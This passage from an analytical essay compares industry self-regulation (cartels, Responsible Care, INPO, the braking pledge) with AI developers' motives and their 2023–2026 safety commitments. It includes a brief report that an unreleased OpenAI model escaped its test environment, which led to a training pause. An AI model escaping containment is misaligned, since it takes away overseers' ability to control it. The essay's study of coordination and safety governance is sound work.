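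Firms outside an agreement could make it pointless even if every member kept it. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members soon gave up their agreement.

The evidence also supports the link between patience and stability, at least for individual firms. A cartel with a member that earned too little to cover its interest payments was about 3.4 times as likely to break up in any given year from internal causes or outside competition. Market interest rates made no clear difference in this sample. But Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cases from 1961 to 2013 and found that American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

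### Quotas and buy-backs

Four fifths of the 81 cartels assigned territories, customers or market shares to their members. A market-share quota fixes each firm's relative standing as well as its sales. It also makes cheating easier to spot, because a firm that exceeds its share has sold too much even if total demand has changed.

A third of the cartels also agreed in advance on how members that sold more than their quotas would compensate those that sold less. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from producers that had sold less than theirs.

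Suppose firms A and B each have a quota of 100 tonnes, and both make the product for $4 a tonne and sell it for $10. A then takes 20 tonnes of sales from B, so A gains $120 and B loses $120. If A has a rivalry weight of 0.5, this is worth 180 to it. A fine of $120 paid to an outsider would still leave A better off by 60. But if A has to buy 20 tonnes from B at $10 each, it pays $120 more than it would have spent making them, and B recovers the $120 it lost. This cancels A's entire benefit, and would do so at any rivalry weight. Making a rivalrous firm compensate its victim therefore deters it more than an equal fine would.

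Cartels with compensation schemes lasted longer. Their rate of "natural death", which counts cartels that ended through amnesty applications but not through other antitrust action, was 86% lower than that of similar cartels without them. Trust may explain part of the difference, since firms that already trust each other find it easier to set up such a scheme.

Cartels that punished a member had about four times the rate of natural death, meaning collapse without antitrust intervention. This is compatible with the repeated-game models, in which the threat of punishment deters firms from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found that threat in nearly every cartel, but only 19% of cartels carried it out, often during a dispute about the agreement's terms. Punishment may have been a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause of its failure.

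A safety agreement could use compensation too, by requiring a developer that releases early to give its extra revenue to the rivals that waited. But a lead in AI capability, unlike tonnes of vitamins, is not easy to measure or return.

### Pay tied to rivals' results

Outsiders can rarely observe how much a firm's managers want to beat a competitor, but they can learn something about this from the managers' pay contracts. Under relative performance evaluation, a manager earns more when the firm does well and less when a comparison group does well. If pay depends on the firm's profit minus half of a rival's profit, the contract gives the manager a rivalry weight of 0.5, regardless of how the manager feels about the rival.

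Such contracts should make collusion harder, as Matsumura and Matsushima's duopoly result implies when both managers have the same weight. But weights often differ between firms. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, worked out what happens then in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. Let S be the sum of the two managers' weights and P their product. The critical discount factor can be written as

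δ* = (3 + S − P)² / [(3 + S − P)² + 4(2 + S)(1 − P)].

Raising either weight raises δ*, so more rivalry still makes collusion more fragile. But if the average weight stays the same, as it does in the table (at 0.5), making the weights less equal lowers δ*.

| Managers' weights | δ* | Output share of the more rivalrous firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.59 | 60% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.57 | 67% |

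The last column shows how this is possible. Guigou and de Lamirande let the firms divide the market so that both are equally tempted to cheat, which gives the more rivalrous manager a larger share. With an equal split, a manager with a weight of 1 would prefer open competition to colluding with a manager whose weight is 0. Unequal rivalry is therefore a problem for a safety agreement that requires the same of every developer, unless the most rivalrous one is already ahead.

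The best evidence on actual contracts seems at first to contradict the theory. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020) covers 2,026 large American companies between 1998 and 2014, 106 of which belonged to a cartel at some point. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to tie the chief executive's pay to how the firm did against named peers, and 130% more likely in concentrated industries. When the authorities broke up a cartel, its members became about five times as likely to drop such pay.

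Bloomfield and colleagues favour the explanation that shareholders normally avoid this kind of pay because it rewards a manager for hurting rivals, for instance through a price war that costs both firms money. A cartel limits such attacks, so shareholders can use peer comparisons to judge a manager without rewarding or blaming them for conditions that affect the whole industry. Two further results fit this account. Firms with peer-based pay sold more and spent more on advertising relative to their assets when they were outside cartels, but not when they were inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues also report that cartel membership predicted later use of peer-based pay, whereas such pay did not predict joining a cartel.

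So a firm's use of peer-based pay is poor evidence that it won't cooperate. But the study doesn't show that such pay is harmless to an agreement, because it counts only years in which a cartel was still operating. If peer-based pay ended some cartels quickly, those cartels would contribute few years to the data.

By contrast, Ha, Ma and Žaldokas (2024), in *Motivating Collusion*, found that chief executives of firms near four regional US antitrust offices began to earn more when local rivals did well. This change followed the Department of Justice's decision to close those offices in 2013 to save money, which made local collusion safer. In effect, shareholders had lowered the managers' rivalry weight, perhaps below zero. Joh (1999), in *Strategic Managerial Incentive Compensation In Japan*, describes such pay as a way for managers to commit to softer competition.

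The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bloomfield and colleagues examined the written terms of contracts, while Ha and colleagues mainly found changes in what boards actually paid, with little change in the written terms. A board can offer the chief executive a contractual bonus for beating competitors and still reward cooperation with them in other ways. Estimates of a firm's rivalry weight from its published contracts are therefore likely to be wrong fairly often.

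The contracts also create less rivalry than their popularity suggests. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) analysed more than 350,000 American executive contracts and found that only about 10% of performance goals were relative. About 40% of the firms using relative pay in 2021 compared themselves only with a broad index such as the S&P 500. A manager can't do much to hurt the whole stock market, so this comparison gives little reason to break an agreement with one competitor.

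### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, when public trust in chemical companies was low. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. The association's members promised to follow codes on pollution and plant safety. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted such codes in industries that the public regards as dangerous or untrustworthy.

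Firms in an industry share a reputation, which gives them a reason to act together but also a reason to leave the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A member of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, could do nothing and still benefit from its competitors' improvements, and for years the program had no real way to stop this.

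In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. The industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that public pressure and more efficient production accounted for most of the industry's progress.

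In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants over the period 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their analysis tried to correct for the possibility that companies with stubborn pollution problems were keener to join.

The same researchers found much better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of nearly 70%. The difference makes sense if firms keep the promises that also protect themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. But the evidence on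 pollution is mixed, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found voluntary programmes anywhere from quite effective to counterproductive.

In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring every member to be certified by an independent auditor, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. The poor results on pollution predate that change, so they are evidence against unchecked promises rather than industry agreements in general.

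### INPO

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

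INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like and where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president revealed the grades to the chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the operator money.

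The meetings gave chief executives who hated being last a reason to improve safety, because the ranking measured safety and the other chief executives saw the result.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the operating company's board to act, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the regulator's backing.

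It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, which suggests operators were running them much better. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

The operators also barely competed with each other. In INPO's early years, most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by a state regulator, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to another member. Many plants later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at those plants did not get worse and, on some measures, improved. Competition doesn't necessarily undermine such an arrangement,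 at least when safe plants also run more days a year and so earn more.

The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It expected this institute to face more difficulty, because oil companies would worry about revealing commercial secrets to competitors. AI developers would presumably have the same worry about inspectors from rival laboratories.

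### The braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new light vehicles in the United States by the production year beginning in September 2022. The system brakes by itself when the car is about to hit something and the driver doesn't react. Together the companies sold more than 99% of new cars in the country, so almost no competitor could gain by staying out.

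The federal road safety agency and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, arranged the pledge and published each company's progress every year. Companies met the target when at least 95% of their vehicles had the system. Ten had met it by August 2020, and all 20 had by August 2023.

This is an excellent record, but the promise was fairly easy to keep. Systems were tested on a track at 12 and 25 miles an hour, and one qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in either test or by 5 in both. In 2024 the agency issued a rule requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, and to detect pedestrians. The carmakers' trade association sued to block that rule in January 2025.

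The threat of regulation probably helped the pledge too. Two months before the pledge, consumer groups had asked the agency to make the system compulsory, and the agency defended the voluntary route as up to three years faster than writing a rule. Sensors were also getting cheaper, and the insurers' institute was already rewarding cars with good braking systems in its public ratings. Some of the 20 companies would surely have fitted the system anyway, though nobody knows in how many cars.

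### Conditions for keeping an agreement

| | Who checked | Penalty for a breach | Shared reputation | Cost to a firm's place in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels | Members, auditors or trade associations | Buy-backs, sometimes a price war | Little | Quotas fixed each firm's share |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the members themselves | Almost none | Strong | Some, since non-members avoided the expense |
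| INPO | Inspectors, including staff of other operators | Embarrassment, higher premiums, action by the regulator | Very strong | Very little at first |
| Braking pledge | A regulator and an insurers' institute | Bad publicity, a possible rule | Weak | Very little |

A shared reputation was evidently not enough to make firms keep an agreement, since the chemical companies had one and polluted anyway. It also seems not to have been necessary, since the carmakers kept their pledge even though buyers were unlikely to blame Toyota for a feature missing from a Ford. Outside checking looks more important. The successful agreements had it, and Responsible Care lacked it when its members were doing badly on pollution. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, particularly as the well-checked agreements also had a regulator that could step in and required less of their members.

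The cartels are useful evidence because governments were trying to break them up. American and European authorities offered immunity to members that betrayed their partners, yet half of the convicted cartels had lasted at least seven years. Rivals can evidently keep an agreement for a long time without government help if they can see one another's sales and compensate those who lose out. Cartel members had an unusually strong reason to keep theirs, though, because they received the benefit every year as profit, while the benefit of a safety agreement is mostly an accident that doesn't happen.

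INPO and the braking pledge are weak tests of what an AI slowdown would require, because neither made a company risk losing first place to a competitor. The cartels did have to settle who would be ahead, and many of them quarrelled over those terms.

The studies of how long cartels last and whether safety programmes work do not measure how much managers cared about their relative standing, which is the largest gap in this evidence. A cartel that lasted 20 years may have had members with little interest in beating one another, or fierce rivals with a very good buy-back scheme. The record also omits undiscovered cartels, and if rivalrous managers are more likely to report their partners, those cartels were disproportionately run by managers who didn't mind sharing a market. Researchers could at least partly test the effect of rivalry by checking whether cartels broke up sooner when their members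 tied executives' pay to one another's profits. Bloomfield and colleagues compared how often cartel members used such pay, but not how long their cartels survived.

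## What is known of AI developers' motives

Nobody has measured how much AI developers care about their relative standing, but their founders and staff have explained their motives at length in public statements, interviews and private emails released in a lawsuit. They often mention money and distrust of rivals, and seldom a wish to be ahead for its own sake. This may partly be because executives find it less embarrassing to admit to needing money or fearing a reckless competitor than to simply wanting to win.

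### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

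The statement's own page lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than news reports gave. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. In that copy, Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories are not a cross-section of the industry, because nearly half worked at Anthropic, although Google and Meta are far larger companies.

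"Competitive pressure" could mean any of the three motives. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Grace Atwood of Anthropic blamed commercial pressures. Chang Sun of OpenAI described labs and countries racing "out of fear of what other actors will do". Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought that coordination between American labs could be straightforward and that competition with China was the bigger threat. If Zhao is right, rivalry between American companies is not the main obstacle to an agreement.

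Two developers that each had a rivalry weight of 1 could not both gain from slowing down together, so a sincere signature is some evidence of a lower weight. But signing required little sacrifice and committed no company to anything. The statement was also not independent of the employers. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's language. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

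Staff have also supported a competitor when their own employer might have gained from its trouble. In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the US government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to accept these uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of those two companies signed a letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The situation they describe is an assurance game, in which each company would hold out if it knew that the others would. The letter is evidence of goodwill among some staff, but the people who sign such letters are probably among those who care least about beating competitors, and they don't set company policy.

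### The founders' emails

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He later sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). So the court never decided what each side had wanted, but the case made public many emails that their writers probably didn't expect outsiders to read.

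Early emails between OpenAI's founders show distrust of Google. In a May 2015 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and he thought it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, and Musk answered that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI laboratory. Musk also wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The exchange shows both fear of what DeepMind would do and dislike of losing to it.

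By 2017 the founders distrusted one another too. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied for himself and Brockman in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). They feared that the terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They and Musk all worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", so Sutskever and Brockman thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a go-between who told Musk that the pair's only non-negotiable demand seemed to be that no person should have such control. Musk replied to Sutskever's email within ten minutes, saying he had had enough.

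The same email contains evidence of the other two motives. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also wrote that Musk had said he hated being chief executive but needed the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. This is the closest the published emails come to showing a wish for standing for its own sake, but it is Sutskever and Brockman's account of what Musk said, and it concerns his position within a company rather than the company's position among its rivals.

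Musk's OpenAI co-founders risked his funding and their own expected return when they rejected his terms. Their decision is therefore better evidence of distrust than anything they wrote, though they were also protecting their own share of control.

In his later emails, Musk often wrote about who was ahead. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". That December he compared it to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he called hopelessly behind his own SpaceX. These emails could reflect positional concern, but distrust of Google explains them about equally well, because Musk thought AI dangerous in Google's hands and a developer that fell far behind would have no influence over it.

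Brockman expressed the opposite attitude in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Someone who believes this should want an agreement that prevents a disaster, whoever leads under it. However, the line comes from a plan for keeping the "moral high ground", which Brockman called OpenAI's biggest tool. He was also writing to a donor he hoped to keep, so he may have had strategic reasons for saying it, even in a private email.

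The evidence from the trial is weaker, because the witnesses knew what was at stake. Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "speciest" for putting human survival first (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Altman was right, the lawsuit resembled the experiments in which people paid to destroy one another's money, except that weakening a competitor may also be profitable.

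Distrust can start a race as well as prolong one. Musk said in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. He believes this unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### How much money can explain

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier developers. One topic was whether companies would release AI that could do AI research or keep it for themselves. Researchers in 12 interviews mentioned protecting a competitive advantage as a reason to keep it, and researchers in 10 mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release it. A startup founder said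 that labs "need to and want to win against each other", and that they had to raise another $20 billion every year by showing investors growth.

The founder's "need to" is the instrumental motive, and "want to" may be positional concern. The interviews don't show how much of each motive there is, because they were about what companies would do with a particular technology. In addition, most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited didn't take part.

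AI developers have good commercial reasons to want first place. In 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building safe AGI, and the first item was to have the best AI results each year. Investors would presumably pay for computing power only if they saw results, and that computing power would produce the next results. O'Brien (2026) observes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that both sides at the trial agreed that building AI takes enormous amounts of money.

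Developers also compete for staff. In a February 2016 email, Musk said he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. Two months earlier, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that top engineers now attract eight- or nine-figure offers from competitors.

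Developers that plan to sell shares to the public have a further reason to look like winners. Karpf noted in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Slowing down may also worry customers, even if no competitor speeds up. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some customers, though the pledges' effect on the coming share sales was unclear.

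In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how fast three identical labs would race for money alone, with none caring about rank as such. Each lab decides how much computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

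In the main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

The gap arises because a lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

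*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With three labs, an *r* of 0.25%, a π of 0.5 and a κ of 7.5%, this hurdle is about 8.3%. Under the common rule it is only 0.25%, because the rule counts the whole danger and a delay for everyone leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

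If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the share of the gap explained by the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If each lab first had to count all of the danger from its own research, instead of a third of it, that share would be only 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

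Money alone could therefore produce a very fast race. Gan's model can't establish that it does, because he chose κ so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. Suppose each lab also had a rivalry weight of α on its rivals' average payoff. The hurdle would then be

[*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1 + α)π] / (1 − α).

The top line includes α because winning the prize also deprives rivals of it. The formula divides by 1 − α because a catastrophe is less bad for a lab that resents what its rivals would otherwise gain. With an α of 0.5, the labs would race at the same speed if κ were only 2.7%. A year's head start would then multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 1.4, compared with 2.5 in Gan's version. To infer α from the speed of the race, an observer would have to know the commercial value of arriving early, which nobody knows with any precision.

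### The race to the top

If developers compete for recruits and customers, one of them might use that competition to make the others safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and relies on market-like forces to spread it. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

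His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to give X as their reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

The mechanism does not depend on goodwill between companies. A competitor that wants only profit will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than losing good recruits, and one that hates to be last may adopt it too. The desire not to be last apparently motivated nuclear operators when their chief executives saw one another's safety grades.

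Amodei's request to candidates is also evidence about his own motives. A company that cared only about rank would not reveal why it was winning recruits, because competitors could use that information to catch up. Sharing the reason is therefore some evidence of a low rivalry weight, but it is weak because the message also advertises Anthropic and the account comes from Amodei himself.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting dynamic but suspects that some candidates cite X only to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much X matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and so encourages others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he believes even the "top" is far from safe enough.

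Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. Who is right depends on how much influence a company would lose by being second, which neither estimates. Dropping to second place also might not slow the race much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close follower makes the leader cut its safety precautions, so the size of the gap matters more than who is in front.

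Karpf is more suspicious. He points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race, and argues that all of its proposals would benefit the company itself. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

However, a pause can benefit followers as well as leaders, so a company's position in the race is not enough to discredit its proposals. A company's support for terms likely to make it lose its place would be more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that it doesn't always do so and that circumstances have sometimes forced it to act as it did.

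### Telling the motives apart

A developer could truthfully say that it won't slow down alone, and could offer to slow down if its rivals did, whether it wants profit, distrusts its rivals or wants to be first. Public statements are therefore nearly useless for estimating a rivalry weight. Executives' pay contracts wouldn't be conclusive either, since boards in other industries often reward something different from what the contract says.

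Choices are better evidence of developers' motives. Suppose developer A could sign a deal worth 10 to itself and 40 to developer B. If A accepts, its rivalry weight is at most 0.25. If A refuses, its weight may be higher, or it may expect B's gain to reduce its own profit later, or it may fear what a stronger B would do. Deals that rivals make are more informative than deals they turn down, because an acceptance limits the combined strength of these motives, while a refusal could come from any of them.

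OpenAI made at least one such deal. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Until then, OpenAI had evidently been buying computing from the company its founders most feared, and Google had been selling it to a laboratory set up to beat Google. Neither can have had an overwhelming wish to keep money from the other. But we can't derive a useful limit on α without knowing what each gained, and Google may not have considered OpenAI much of a rival then.

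Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) notes that the trial confirmed merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, during Altman's brief removal as chief executive. A merger would have ended the competition between them, but it is harder to tell what the failure of the talks shows about their motives. The talks may have failed because of price, distrust, pride or Altman's return.

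Changing the terms of a refused deal could distinguish between the possible motives for refusing it. The table shows how A would respond if only one motive had led it to refuse.

| Change to the deal | A wants profit | A distrusts B | A wants to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B must pay its gain out to shareholders | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| An equally strong but more careful company replaces B | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
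| B compensates A for any future loss of profit | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

The first row assumes that A wants to be ahead in profit. If A instead wants the most capable model, it won't mind B's shareholders getting richer, and only the other two changes will help identify its motive. Real companies also have mixed motives and seldom explain why they refused. Still, a researcher with access to several negotiations could look for the pattern, and a regulator reviewing licences or sales of computing power between developers might already have some of the records.

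Researchers could also test executives directly. Kirchler and colleagues recruited hundreds of finance professionals for experiments on rank, and a similar study could ask senior AI staff to divide money between themselves and an employee of a competing laboratory. The results would apply to the people tested and might not give α for their company. In 2017, OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on who should control it, and two of them told Altman that they didn't understand what was driving him. Whether a company keeps an agreement may depend on which of its leaders is in charge when keeping it becomes expensive.

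## AI developers' safety commitments from 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, but for three years those promises rarely required a company to let a competitor get ahead. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed its next model. These delays are the best evidence so far of what developers will do when prioritizing safety could put them behind competitors.

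### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public disclosures and found an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, though a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored badly.

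At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and to define in advance which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Google had published one, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report at first. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which it denied.

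Nobody could fine a company for breaking either set of promises, so they resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before it required audits. Keeping most of them also does little harm to a company's relative standing, because a safety test or a published report seldom delays a model by much. The exception is the Seoul promise to stop, because a developer that stopped while its rivals carried on could permanently lose its place. The companies' own frameworks address that possibility.

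### What a company may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less, but on different conditions.

| | When the exception applies | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relax its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment and judging that it adds little to the overall danger. It must stay more protective than the other developer |
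| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own protocols |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue development, while at least matching its competitors' safety efforts |

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a further framework that covers a model's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026).

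Anthropic's position has changed most. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures. The first version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and by 2025 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 revision removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, mainly when it has a significant lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

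Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the argument from distrust, but a company that wanted to keep competing for profit could give the same reasons.

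The new condition has some support in theory. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses until the follower catches up, which is roughly what a promise that depends on having a lead would produce. But in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model, no developer has a significant lead, so none has to stop.

Clauses that make a developer's safety commitments depend on its rivals' conduct also let the least careful developer release all the others from theirs. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. OpenAI's requirement to confirm and announce a change should at least prevent a company from acting on a false rumour about a rival. Google DeepMind's clause has no comparable requirement.

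### The summer pause and the statements of 12 September

Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown on 4 June 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the call, estimated that the length of task AI could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven. Anthropic made the call before the summer's accidents, so they can't have prompted its interest in slowing down. But a company that calls for everyone to pause doesn't commit itself to anything until everyone agrees.

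Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI seems mainly to have been reacting to the accident, although it may also have wanted to limit the damage to its reputation. If it had cared most about staying ahead of its rivals, it would have kept training, and if it had wanted an agreement with them, it would have asked for something in return.

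Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic said it would soon explain how it planned to contribute to coordination.

Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 in the morning, Washington time, on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz, three competitors responded that day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. At 7 that evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

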